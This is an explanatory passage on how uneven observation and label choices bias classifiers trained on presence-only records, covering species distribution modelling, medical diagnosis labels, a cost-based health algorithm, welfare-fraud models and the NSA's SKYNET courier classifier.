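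The published version of the study also reported that the disparity had grown by 35.6% over 20 years. Bulla and Mikula, in *Replication of "Historical redlining is associated with increasing geographical disparities"*, could not reproduce that figure and found a coding error that had multiplied the yearly data. They confirmed with their own models that lower-graded neighborhoods had fewer records. After correction, the relative gap between A and D areas rose from about 100% in the early 2000s to about 350% in 2020, with many fluctuations.

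In absolute terms, the yearly gap was close to zero until about 2010 and reached at most 25 records per square kilometer in 2020. Bulla and Mikula point out that the rise after 2010 coincided with the spread of smartphones and recording apps. The study shows an association, so it can't establish how much of the gap redlining caused. It also did not account for gentrification, as Eos' *Bird Biodiversity Reports Reflect Cities' Redlined Past* notes.

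### Why a wider study area makes a model look better

Choosing the study area is part of choosing the pool. A modeler could map a mountain flower across one valley, one country or one continent. The wider the area, the more of the pool consists of places where the flower obviously can't live.

A model's AUC is the chance that it scores a random occupied cell above a random empty one, counting ties as half. A model that has learned the true chances of presence on the example map, 0.80 for wetland and 0.20 for dry land, has an AUC of 0.80. If we add 16,000 desert cells where the species never lives, and the model scores them all zero, its AUC rises to 0.98, although it is no better at separating occupied from empty cells in the original region.

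The AUC of a much cruder model would rise even more. If the model could tell desert from everything else but could not tell wetland from dry land, its AUC would be 0.50 on the original map and 0.94 on the larger one, even though it would not help a planner choose between wetland and dry land.

Phillips and colleagues describe the same effect for a mountain species in a region with a lot of lowland. A model can get a high AUC by ranking mountains above lowlands, even if it can't tell which mountain habitats the species uses. To avoid this, *SAGE* scores each plant only within its native range. Scoring it over the whole globe would count vast areas as trivially correct absences.

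The wider area may also change the model itself. Adding the desert cuts every original cell type's share of the pool to a fifth of what it was, which multiplies all of their density ratios by five and doesn't change their order. A flexible model can learn this, but a model with a single slope for rainfall has to use that slope everywhere, and the slope that best separates desert from the rest may not best separate wetland from dry land.

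### Target-group background

If observers visit some places more than others, a modeler can draw the unlabeled pool from the places they visited. Observer bias then affects the numerator and denominator of the density ratio in the same way, so it cancels.

Write v(x) for the chance that an observer visits a place with features x, and v̄ for its average over the region. The frequency of x among the visited places is

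p(x | visited) = v(x) · p(x) / v̄.

With this in place of p(x) in the denominator, the density ratio becomes

r(x) = [e(x) / v(x)] · P(y = 1 | x) · v̄ / (cπ).

The observers' habits affect r(x) only through the fraction e(x)/v(x). If the species is equally likely to be recorded at every visited place where it lives, this fraction is constant and r(x) is proportional to the true chance of presence.

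Suppose observers on the example map visited half of the roadside cells and 5% of the remote ones, regardless of habitat, and recorded the species wherever it lived. They would visit 1,100 cells and record the same 550 sightings as before.

| Kind of cell | Share of sightings | Share of random pool | Density ratio | Share of visited cells | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside wetland | 73% | 25% | 2.9 | 45% | 1.6 |
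| Roadside dry | 18% | 25% | 0.73 | 45% | 0.4 |
| Remote wetland | 7.3% | 25% | 0.29 | 4.5% | 1.6 |
| Remote dry | 1.8% | 25% | 0.07 | 4.5% | 0.4 |

When the visited cells are the pool, roads no longer affect the score, and wetland scores four times as high as dry land. The planner would now choose the 2,000 wetland cells. The prevalence is still unknown.

Phillips and colleagues prove the same result for logistic classifiers and Maxent. Their proof assumes that, among places with the same features, observers are no more likely to visit those where the species lives. Their counterexample is a pioneer plant that grows on disturbed ground, so it is more common near roads and towns than the climate would suggest. Observers visit those places too, so the bias doesn't fully cancel unless the features include disturbance.

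In practice, nobody has a list of every place observers visited, including those where they recorded nothing. Phillips and colleagues therefore use "target-group background", the places where people recorded any species from a group they look for in the same way, such as all birds or all vascular plants. *Applying the maximum entropy principle to neural networks enhances multi-species distribution models* says the method should work when people report the group's species together with the one being mapped, as in a volunteer program devoted to birds.

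### The test on 226 species

Phillips and colleagues tested this approach on 226 species from six regions: Ontario, New South Wales, the Australian Wet Tropics, New Zealand, South America and Switzerland. They trained on ordinary sightings, with a median of 57 per species, and tested on data from separate planned surveys.

They modeled each species using four methods and two unlabeled pools. One pool contained 10,000 random places from the region, and the other contained the places with a record of any species in the target group.

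| Method | Average AUC, random pool | Average AUC, target-group pool |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted regression trees | 0.728 | 0.754 |
| Maxent | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| Multivariate adaptive regression splines | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| Generalized additive models | 0.699 | 0.737 |

The choice of pool mattered about as much as the choice of method. Generalized additive models were among the weaker methods when the pool was random places, but with target-group background they did better than Maxent did without it.

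The gains were largest where the sightings were most biased. In Ontario, most sightings came from the populous south. The golden-crowned kinglet, which favors old conifer forest, lives across most of the province. With a random pool, Maxent's AUC for the kinglet was 0.34, which is worse than guessing, because the model had largely learned where observers go. With target-group background, the AUC rose to 0.84. The model then predicted the bird across much of the less-visited north and excluded mainly the deciduous southern tip.

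Results for Switzerland also improved, even though its records were extensive and of high quality. The records came only from forested areas, so a random pool included land that could support forest but currently has none. The average fell only in South America, for Maxent and boosted regression trees, and the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

Part of the improvement may have come from the location of the test sites. In most groups, the survey sites used for testing clustered in the same kinds of places as the sightings, so target-group background also focused the training on the conditions at those sites. Phillips and colleagues think this contributed to the gains for the three methods other than Maxent. In two groups of Australian plants whose survey sites did not follow the sightings closely, the average AUC barely changed.

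The comparison depended on the surveys' recorded absences. When Phillips and colleagues instead tested Maxent on telling survey presences from random places, the random pool appeared better, with an AUC of 0.820 versus 0.717. The survey presences were mostly in well-visited areas, so a model could score well on this test by predicting where people go.

They also tried removing from the pool every site where someone had recorded the species being modeled. This treats the remaining sites as true absences, which would make sense if observers listed everything they saw. Removing these sites made very little difference.

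### When the target group has preferences of its own

The records of a target group show where its species live as well as where people looked. Suppose some member of the group lives in 90% of the wetland cells and 30% of the dry ones on the example map, and visitors record it in every cell they visit where it lives. The pool then contains 450 roadside wetland cells, 150 roadside dry cells, 45 remote wetland cells and 15 remote dry cells.

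The effect of roads still cancels, but so does part of the habitat preference. The density ratio is now proportional to the species' chance of presence divided by the group's, which is 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 for wetland and 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 for dry land. The true preference of 4 to 1 therefore appears as about 1.3 to 1.

The ranking is still correct for this species, but it can be wrong for others. A species that lives in 60% of the wetland cells and 30% of the dry ones would have ratios proportional to 0.67 and 1.00, so the model would rank dry land above wetland even though the species is twice as common in wetland. Target-group background shows where a species is common relative to its group, which can differ from where it is most common.

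Fithian and colleagues criticize the method because it can't distinguish places that nobody can reach from places where all the species in the group are rare. In the redlining example, drawing the pool from all bird records would correct for a shortage of birdwatchers in D areas. But if the lack of trees also makes most bird species scarcer there, the correction would hide their scarcity too.

They also criticize how often each place enters the pool. In the version they describe, the modeler divides the region into grid cells and draws equally from every cell with at least one recorded species. A cell with one record counts as much as a cell with a thousand, so the pool doesn't reflect how much more often people visit some accessible places than others.

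Suppose the target group has 20 species, each living in half the cells of every kind. Observers record each species independently in 50% of the roadside cells where it lives and 5% of the remote ones. Then 99.7% of roadside cells and 40% of remote cells have at least one record, so the pool has 2.5 roadside cells for every remote one. The observers' bias is 10 to 1, so a fourfold bias remains, just large enough to give roadside dry land the same score as remote wetland. Counting each cell once for every species recorded there would restore the 10 to 1 ratio in the pool.

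### Pooling sightings with planned surveys

Fithian and colleagues propose adding data from planned surveys, which can separate where observers go from where the species lives. Surveying more sites near a city yields more presences there but also more absences, so an uneven choice of sites doesn't by itself make the species look more common near the city. Surveys contain few records of rare species, so the method uses surveys to measure the bias in the sightings and the sightings to add detail about where species live.

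For each species k, the model has an intensity λₖ, the number of individuals per unit of area, and a reporting probability bₖ, the chance that someone reports an individual:

ln λₖ = αₖ + βₖ · x and ln bₖ = γₖ + δ · z.

Here x contains the environmental features and z contains features that affect observers, such as distance to a road or the coast. The sightings have intensity λₖ · bₖ. The chance of finding the species in a surveyed plot of area A is 1 − exp(−Aλₖ), which doesn't involve bₖ. The modeler chooses the coefficients that best fit both kinds of data for all species together.

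The slopes δ have no subscript k because the model assumes the bias has the same pattern for every species. If people report one plant five times as readily near Sydney as elsewhere, the model assumes they do the same for the others. On the example map, surveys might show that another species is equally common beside roads and away from them, while its sightings are ten times as frequent beside roads. The factor of ten must then come from the observers. Dividing the wetland species' roadside sightings by ten would reveal its 4 to 1 preference, even if no survey had looked for that species.

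Without surveys, Fithian and colleagues would have to use access variables to separate the two effects, which is often hard. In southeastern Australia, for example, most people live near the coast, and the daily temperature range also changes with distance from the coast. It is therefore hard to tell from sightings alone whether a tree prefers the coastal climate or is just reported more often there because more people live nearby.

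They tested the method on 36 species of eucalypts and related trees, with an average of 764 sightings per species and 32,612 surveyed sites. For each test they held out rectangular blocks of land, so that the test sites weren't next to the training sites. They reported the AUC for 23 species, and gave the methods that used surveys 1,000 survey sites for each species. The averages over these 23 species are as follows.

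| Training data | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Surveys of the species | 0.881 |
| Surveys and sightings of the species | 0.891 |
| Sightings of all 36 species, with target-group background | 0.896 |
| Surveys and sightings of all 36 species | 0.905 |

Pooling all the data came within 0.01 of the best method for 22 of the 23 species. Target-group background came second, although it used no survey data. Its defects hurt performance less here than relying on 1,000 survey sites alone did.

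For the grey gum *Eucalyptus punctata*, uncorrected sightings suggest that most of the trees are near Sydney and the coast, while the pooled model's correction shifts many of the predicted trees to the less-visited country farther west. The pooled model ranked places equally well for this species whether it used all or none of the species' own survey data.

The shared-bias assumption is only approximately true. It would fail if people in Sydney recorded one species and people in Newcastle recorded another. When Fithian and colleagues checked it, the grey gum still had too many coastal sightings after the shared correction, though the correction did improve the predictions. They let γₖ differ between species, and the estimates suggest that observers put more effort into recording the rarer ones. Estimating how many trees of a species there are therefore still requires survey data for that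 species.

### The SAGE benchmark

The benchmark *SAGE* repeats the comparison of pools on a much larger scale. It covers 5,771 plant species, with about 90 million sightings for training and 53,336 surveyed vegetation plots for testing.

One experiment changed only the unlabeled pool used to train a neural network that models all the species together. The average AUC was 80.1% with random points spread evenly over the world's land, 85.5% with target-group background, and 84.5% with both. Changes to the network had much smaller effects. Making it wider and deeper added about 0.2 percentage points, and a more elaborate design added another 0.3 but took about 35 times as long to train.

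*SAGE* also sorts the species into four groups by splitting two measures at their medians. Sampling effort is the share of one-kilometer cells in a species' native range that have a record of any species in the dataset. Relative prevalence is the share of those visited cells that have a record of the species itself. A plant can have a low relative prevalence because it is rare or because observers ignore it, and the sightings alone aren't enough to tell which.

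The published results by group don't isolate the effect of the pool. The closest comparison is between results before and after the last step in building the network, which replaced the mixed pool with target-group background alone but also added weights to balance common and rare species.

| Sampling of the range | How often people record the species | AUC before | AUC after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
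| Sparse | Rarely | 85.0% | 86.5% | 1.5 |
| Sparse | Often | 82.1% | 83.8% | 1.7 |
| Dense | Rarely | 87.1% | 87.9% | 0.8 |
| Dense | Often | 83.9% | 84.9% | 1.0 |

The gains were larger for species with sparsely sampled ranges. For the average species, most of this step's gain came from the choice of unlabeled pool. Target-group background alone raised the AUC from 84.5% to 85.5%, and the weights added another 0.3 points.

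An earlier step merged all the records within each one-kilometer cell. Without merging, a sighting of one plant and a background point contributed by another could fall in the same cell, giving the network identical features with contradictory labels. Merging raised the AUC by 2.4 points for rarely recorded species in sparsely sampled ranges, but lowered it by 0.1 to 0.5 points for species in densely sampled ranges.

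The final network did about as well on average (85.8%) as random forests (85.9%), an older method that averages many decision trees and models each species separately. Both used target-group background. The network did better on rarely recorded species with densely sampled ranges, while random forests did better on species with sparsely sampled ranges, especially frequently recorded ones.

The surveyed plots are also unevenly spread, with more in Europe, Australia and the United States than in the tropics, so the concern that Phillips and colleagues raised about their own test sites may apply here too. Some of the regions with the fewest sightings, where a good choice of pool should matter most, also have few plots for checking the maps.

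## When does the classifier rely on proxy features?

A modeler can deal with uneven observation by working on the features as well as by choosing the unlabeled pool. A classifier trained on records will use any feature that helps predict which cases have a record, even if it is unrelated to the true class. A proxy feature predicts the label because it tracks something else, such as who gets checked.

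### Why training rewards a proxy

On the example map, the score is ten times as high beside a road as away from one, and four times as high in wetland as on dry land. Only the wetland difference reflects where the species lives. The table shows the lowest average logarithmic loss a classifier can reach with each set of features, first when trained on the records and then when trained on the true classes.

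| Features | Loss on the records | Loss on the true classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.693 |
| Road | 0.340 | 0.693 |
| Wetland | 0.370 | 0.500 |
| Both | 0.306 | 0.500 |

The road feature would be useless if the training file contained the true classes, but on the records it lowers the loss about twice as much as the wetland feature does. A modeler who kept only the feature that lowers the loss most would keep the road feature, and the resulting map would separate occupied from empty cells no better than guessing. Testing on held-out records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same observers made those records.

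Taking the logarithm of the product formula shows where a feature can enter the score:

ln P(s = 1 | x) = ln e(x) + ln P(y = 1 | x).

For the wetland species, the road feature affects only the first term, which describes selection into the record. The wetland feature affects only the second term, so the fourfold difference it makes is correct.

Many features affect both the chance of having a condition and the chance that it's recorded. Suppose 10% of a clinic's younger patients and 20% of its older patients have diabetes. Older people see a doctor more often, so 60% of their cases are on file, compared with 30% for the younger patients. Then 3% of the younger patients and 12% of the older ones have a recorded diagnosis. The older patients are four times as likely to have a recorded diagnosis, but only twice as likely to have diabetes. A classifier that uses age therefore exaggerates the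 difference in risk, but removing age would make it miss a real difference.

As the wetland and roadside species showed, we can't tell from the records alone which terms a feature affects. Kusner and Loftus make the same point about causes in general in a 2020 article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Many different causal models can produce the same data set, so the modeler also needs experiments or expert knowledge.

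### Why deleting the feature often fails

One remedy for a feature that affects only selection is to delete it. This works on the example map only because no other feature indicates where the roads are and roads are equally common in both habitats. Without the road feature, the classifier gives wetland a score of 0.22 and dry land 0.055, which is the correct ratio of 4 to 1.

Suppose the file also contains a satellite measurement of artificial light, and that 90% of roadside cells and 10% of remote cells are lit at night, whatever their habitat. After the modeler deletes the road feature, the classifier can use light in its place. Lit wetland scores 0.364, lit dry land 0.091, unlit wetland 0.076 and unlit dry land 0.019. The classifier again ranks some dry land above some wetland, this time lit dry land above unlit wetland, and the modeler may not notice that light has replaced the road feature.

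Kusner and Loftus describe the same difficulty with algorithms that advise judges on parole. A developer might remove ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offenses, which can reflect racial bias in policing. Removing all the data that reflects such bias could leave none.

Deleting the road feature can also distort the effect of a feature that belongs in the model. Suppose there is no light measurement, but roads run through only 10% of the wetland cells and 90% of the dry ones. The 2,000 wetland cells then have 152 records, and the 2,000 dry cells have 182. Without the road feature, the classifier scores wetland at 0.076 and dry land at 0.091, even though the species prefers wetland. Habitat now predicts where observers go, and the classifier has no other feature to account for their effect on the records.

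With the road feature in the file, the classifier could still compare wetland with dry land separately beside roads and away from them. Both comparisons would give the correct ratio of 4 to 1. It can therefore be better to keep a selection feature during training and remove its effect afterwards.

### Holding access at a common value

This is the method that Warton and colleagues proposed for sightings. They divide the features into environmental variables x and observer bias variables z, such as the distance to a road, and fit a Poisson point process with both:

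ln λ = α + β · x + δ · z.

To draw the map, they replace z with the same value a everywhere:

ln λ = α + β · x + δ · a.

The differences between places on the map now come only from the environment. If *a* is set to zero distance from a road and a town, the map shows how many sightings to expect if every place were that easy to reach. A different value of *a* would multiply all the predictions by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged. On the example map, treating every cell as roadside gives 0.40 for wetland and 0.10 for dry land, and treating every cell as remote gives 0.04 and 0.01.

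The model estimates δ, the size of the observer bias, from the sightings, so the modeler doesn't need to know it in advance. The modeler must still decide which variables belong in z. For the roadside species, holding the road feature constant would remove the species' real preference for roadsides from the predictions.

The method also requires that access change the number of sightings by the same factor in every habitat. If observers waded into wetlands beside a road but avoided remote ones, the effect of habitat on the records would depend on access. Warton and colleagues argue that no method could then give a valid description, free of observer bias, of how the species responds to its environment.

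They tested the method on 62 species of trees and shrubs from the myrtle family, in the same region near Sydney that Warton and Shepherd used. The environmental variables were the number of fires since 1943, minimum and maximum temperature, and rainfall. The observer bias variables were distance to main roads and distance to urban areas. They trained on chance sightings and tested on planned surveys that recorded absences. To separate the training and test locations, they divided the region into blocks 32 kilometers wide, trained on four fifths of them, and tested on the rest.

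The correction improved the predictions for 52 of the 62 species and made them worse for the other ten. The average gain in AUC was 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 2.6%. That is a small gain for a region where access varies a great deal, from dense suburbs to wilderness.

They also compared the method with a version of target-group background that used the sightings of the other 61 species as the pool. Holding access constant gave better predictions for 40 species and worse ones for 22. The average difference in AUC was only 0.6%, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.4% to 1.6%). Four species pulled the average down. The access model fitted poorly for them, and their AUCs were about 10% higher with target-group background. The region may also have put target-group background at a disadvantage, because the number of species varied more than tenfold from place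 to place.

Warton and colleagues penalized the coefficients in all the models and chose the penalty strength that gave the best predictions of the survey data. This made the comparison less noisy, but a modeler who has only sightings could not tune the penalty this way. The results therefore show how the methods compare when each is tuned on survey data.

The correction visibly changed the map for one species, *Eucalyptus apiculata*. Most of its sightings are near main roads, and many are near Sydney. Adding the two distances improved the model's fit to the sightings, and holding them constant moved some of the predicted trees into places that are hard to reach, such as Wollemi National Park, about 150 kilometers northwest of the city. But the map's accuracy, as measured by AUC, hardly improved. Warton and colleagues suggest that this species had too few sightings for a good estimate of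 the bias.

### When access and habitat go together

The method works less well when access and environment are correlated, as they were near Sydney. Main roads there tend to follow ridgetops, for example. The distances to roads and towns were moderately correlated with elevation, and therefore with most of the environmental variables. Warton and colleagues expect such correlations to be typical.

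If only 20 of the 2,000 wetland cells on the example map were beside a road, those cells would have about eight records, and the roadside comparison between wetland and dry land would depend on them. If only 20 dry cells were away from roads, the comparison there would be even less reliable, because the expected number of records in those cells is 0.2. The method would still be right on average in a large enough region, but its estimates on this map would be very uncertain.

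If every wetland cell were remote and every dry cell were beside a road, no wetland and dry cells with the same road access could be compared. Wetland would score 0.04 and dry land 0.10. Those scores would fit a species that prefers wetland by 4 to 1 and observers who prefer roads by 10 to 1, but they would fit equally well if the species preferred dry land by 2.5 to 1 and the observers had no preference.

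Distance to a road may also be a poor measure of where observers go. *Novel methods to correct for observer and sampling bias*, which uses plant records from the European Alps, warns that access variables may not capture the bias well enough, depending on how people sampled the species. It proposes one method that uses variables more directly related to sampling effort and another that resamples the sightings before fitting the model. *Correcting for observer bias behaviour* criticizes using a common value because it implies that all observers behave the same way. The model estimates a single δ for a birdwatcher who walks the same path every morning and a botanist who drives to remote valleys, even though they respond to roads differently.

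### Illness and recorded illness

A diagnosis enters a medical record only if the patient sees a doctor who orders the right test, interprets it correctly and records the result. Features that reflect how much medical care a person uses can therefore predict a diagnosis even if they are unrelated to the disease.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, found this pattern with strokes. They used emergency department patients' records to predict who would soon be diagnosed with a stroke. A previous stroke was a strong predictor, but so were a past colon cancer screening and a past case of sinusitis, though it seems unlikely that either could cause a stroke. Both are signs that a person uses a lot of medical care, which also makes them more likely to have a mild stroke examined and recorded. Someone with the same stroke risk who avoids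 doctors would get a lower score.

However, use of care is related to health as well as to selection. Sick people see doctors more often, so a long medical history is some evidence of poor health. Deleting the history would discard that evidence, and so would setting it to the same value for every patient. PURPLE doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes that frequent and infrequent visitors in the same group are equally likely to get a diagnosis.

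Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress that health data measure neither the outcome y nor the features x perfectly. If a model uses a diagnosis of high blood pressure as a feature to predict strokes, it treats a person with normal blood pressure like one whose blood pressure has never been taken. They warn that algorithms trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

Doctors' decisions about whom to test can create differences between groups. In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) found that doctors in Florida were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. This comparison is possible because later evidence can show that a patient had a stroke even if the first diagnosis was wrong. Philip and Ozkaya then compared the doctors' testing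 decisions with a machine learning model's predictions of stroke risk.

Such a gap distorts a classifier more when doctors miss more strokes overall, even if they always miss twice as large a share in the second group as in the first. If they missed 10% in the first group and 20% in the second, the records would contain 90 and 80 of every 100 strokes, and a classifier that could tell the groups apart would underestimate the second group's relative risk by about 11%. If they missed 40% and 80%, the records would contain 60 and 20, and the classifier would underestimate it by two thirds.

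Testing can also depend on an earlier model's score. Vawdrey (2026) studied a Pennsylvania health system's program that used a machine learning model to decide whom to contact about colorectal cancer screening. The study compared people with risk scores just above and just below the program's cut-off, whose predicted risks were nearly the same. The program raised the share who had a colonoscopy within three months by 6.0 percentage points, from about 3% to about 9%, an increase of 214%. Within six months the increase was 6.9 points, or 117%.

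The program succeeded in getting people at high risk screened. As a result, in the data used to train a later classifier on recorded cancers, the old score predicts who had a colonoscopy as well as who is likely to have cancer. If the old model used a feature that affected only the disease before the program began, that feature can now affect selection too.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

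In the stroke example, the label would be correct if doctors found and recorded every stroke. Other labels would be wrong even if the records were complete. A well-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It was meant to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

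In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and training objective, and the patients' later health records. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

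At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above this cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race as a feature, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The gap in health arose because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, such as poor transport and jobs that leave no time for appointments, and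 to distrust and discrimination in the health system. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap.

To test the effect of the label, they trained three new models on the same features, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-scoring 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

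The 26.7% is a better estimate than the 46.5% of what a hospital could achieve by changing the label, because the larger figure comes from a simulation that used the patients' actual health, which a model can only predict.

Doctors made the final decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the same enrollment rates, would have made it 18.3%. Enrolling the same number by predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2%.

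The remedies for uneven recording don't apply to a label like cost. Every patient has a cost on file, so there are no missing positives for weighting to correct, and even a perfect record of spending would not measure need. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless uses the term "label bias" for both problems. In its model, labels flip at random, with a probability that depends only on the true class and the person's group. If negatives never become positives, the model gives the same formula as PURPLE. Cost fits this model less well. Some negatives do become positives, as when a White patient with an expensive but minor complaint counts as needy, and spending depends on much more than need and race.

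Favier and colleagues also explain why adjusting the labels to give both groups the same share of positives isn't enough. The adjustment has to correct the labels that are wrong, or it may move the data even further from the truth. A hospital could raise the share of Black patients in the program by admitting more of those with high costs and still overlook the ones who are very ill but rarely see a doctor.

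Replacing cost with a measure of health can bring back the problem of uneven recording. The number of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file. If doctors also underdiagnose Black patients, the true gap in health is larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and found that Black patients were less healthy on these too than White patients with the same score. Such measurements depend less on a doctor's judgment than diagnoses do, but a patient has a blood sugar reading only if someone ordered the test.

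## How do the deployer's judgments become the objective?

The health systems that used predicted cost to choose patients for extra care in effect accepted a judgment about who needed it, though nobody presented it as one. A deployer is the organization that decides what a classifier trains on and how to use its scores. Every deployer makes several such judgments, and each one changes a particular term in the mathematics.

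### Six decisions and their terms

Suppose a deployer collects confirmed positives and a pool separately and assumes SCAR. Multiplying the density ratio by an assumed class prior, written π̂, gives an estimated probability for each case. With a cut-off t, the deployer flags a case when

π̂ · p(x | s = 1) / p(x) > t.

| Decision | Term |
|---|---|
| Whom to check | e(x), which shapes the numerator |
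| What counts as a confirmed case | y, which also shapes the numerator |
| Which cases form the pool | p(x), the denominator |
| How common the class is | π̂ |
| What to measure about each case | x |
| How high a score must be before someone acts | t |

If SCAR is false, the density ratio is e(x) · P(y = 1 | x) / (cπ), as before. Substituting this and rearranging turns the rule into a condition on the true probability:

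P(y = 1 | x) > t · (π / π̂) · (c / e(x)).

The deployer sets one cut-off, but uneven checking makes the effective cut-off differ between kinds of case. On the example map, with t = 0.5 and the correct prior, the rule marks a roadside cell as occupied if its true chance of presence is above 0.275. A remote cell would need a chance above 2.75, but a chance can't exceed 1, so the rule never marks a remote cell as occupied. Likewise, if inspectors catch one group's offenders at twice the average rate, the effective cut-off for that group is half the one the deployer set.

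The condition also depends on the cut-off t and the estimated fraud rate π̂ only through their ratio. A deployer who doubles the estimated rate therefore flags the same people as one who halves the cut-off, even though only the change to the cut-off looks like a policy decision.

A cut-off implies a view of how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm does harm A, a missed case does harm M, and p is the chance that the case is positive, flagging it reduces the expected harm when p · M > (1 − p) · A. The best cut-off is therefore

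t = A / (A + M).

A cut-off of 0.5 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and a cut-off of 0.1 treats a miss as nine times as bad. In practice, the number of staff often determines the cut-off. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its welfare recipients by their risk of fraud and referred the top 10% for investigation, about 1,000 people a year, according to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. Hiring more investigators would have lowered the cut-off, even if nobody had changed their mind about the harm of a needless investigation.

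The definition of y can change the results just as much. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency checked a random sample of parents who had claimed pay for days spent caring for a sick child, and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of the applications. The caseworkers did not establish whether the parents had meant to cheat, but the agency counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud. Lighthouse Reports calculated in *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* that this rule labeled nearly a quarter of the applications with errors as fraud. A four-day rule would have reduced that share to just over 6%, and fraud as a share of all applications from almost 5% to a little over 1%.

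The choice of features determines which people the classifier can tell apart. Rotterdam's model used 315 features, including language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports ran the model on two copies of the training data, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and another in which everyone had good Dutch. The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often in the poor-Dutch copy. Rotterdam later concluded that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

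### Why the decisions don't appear as goals

The formula for the training loss is the same whatever the training file describes. The deployer's decisions determine which cases are in the file, which columns describe them and what the label column contains, but by the time training starts, these decisions look like data. The assumed prior and the cut-off are single numbers in the code, and a programmer may keep a default such as 0.5.

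An organization's written goal is usually something like finding terrorists or treating applicants fairly. A low loss shows only that the classifier's scores fit the labels, which may not reflect that goal.

People often use the data they happen to have without weighing the alternatives. For example, researchers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) trained a classifier on the seven phones that colleagues had given them.

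### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of slides, dated June 2012, about a search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. Edward Snowden leaked them, and the news website The Intercept (2015) published them with an article about a journalist named in the slides.

The researchers had metadata for about 55 million phones, which recorded calls and locations but not the content of the calls. All the phones had been in Pakistan, and none had been anywhere else except Afghanistan. For each phone they calculated 80 features, such as how many different cell towers it had used and how many calls it received per day. Their confirmed positives were seven phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders.

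For the pool, they drew 100,000 random phones and made the assumption stated on one slide: "Assume that random draws of Pakistani selectors are nontargets." A selector is an identifier such as a phone number. The assumption causes little error for couriers, because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random 100,000 would include only about two.

The word "nontargets" is less accurate when other people who interested the agency are counted. The researchers estimated that 500 random phones would include, on average, 0.64 that were already "tasked", or assigned for surveillance. At that rate, about 130 of the 100,000 supposed nontargets would already have been targets.

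The choice of pool also affected how good the results looked. The first detector averaged the couriers' features and scored each phone by its closeness to that average. Its error rate in early experiments was 10–20% at the cut-off where the miss and false-alarm rates were equal. It did much worse when the researchers compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the US or its closest intelligence partners. The earlier pool probably included phones that were easy to rule out.

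A random forest did far better. The researchers held out one courier at a time, trained the forest on the other six and the random phones, and then scored the held-out courier. At a cut-off that missed half the couriers, the false-alarm rate was 0.18%, compared with 20% for the better version of the first detector.

That rate is low, but 0.18% of 55 million is 99,000 phones. If 100 of the 55 million belonged to couriers, the forest would flag 50 of them along with about 99,000 other phones, so only about one flagged phone in 2,000 would be a courier's. The slides contain no estimate of how many couriers there were. Without that number, which corresponds to π, nobody can work out how likely a flagged phone is to be a courier's.

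The miss rate is also very uncertain with only seven couriers. If the forest caught four of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar couriers it would catch runs from 18% to 90%.

### Phones with "interesting" travel

To get more positives, the researchers searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the phone numbers in them. They kept the mobile phones whose travel patterns looked "interesting" in a tracking tool. Adding these phones to the training data lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.008%, or about 4,400 of the 55 million phones. If the country had 100 couriers, about one in 90 flagged phones would now belong to a courier.

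| Training positives | False-alarm rate when missing half | False alarms in 55 million | Existing targets in top 500 | Existing targets in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Seven couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 | 6 |

A rate of 0.008% means eight of the 100,000 phones in the test. With so few, chance alone makes anything from about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms plausible.

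The added phones changed what counted as a confirmed case. A phone now qualified if it appeared in a report that mentioned couriers and a researcher thought its travel looked unusual, even if nobody had established that its owner was a courier. The filter also made the labeling probability, e(x), depend on travel. A courier who seldom left home could not be among the added phones, so e(x) from this second source was zero for such couriers. The forest would then associate couriers with unusual travel partly because the researchers had selected phones that showed it.

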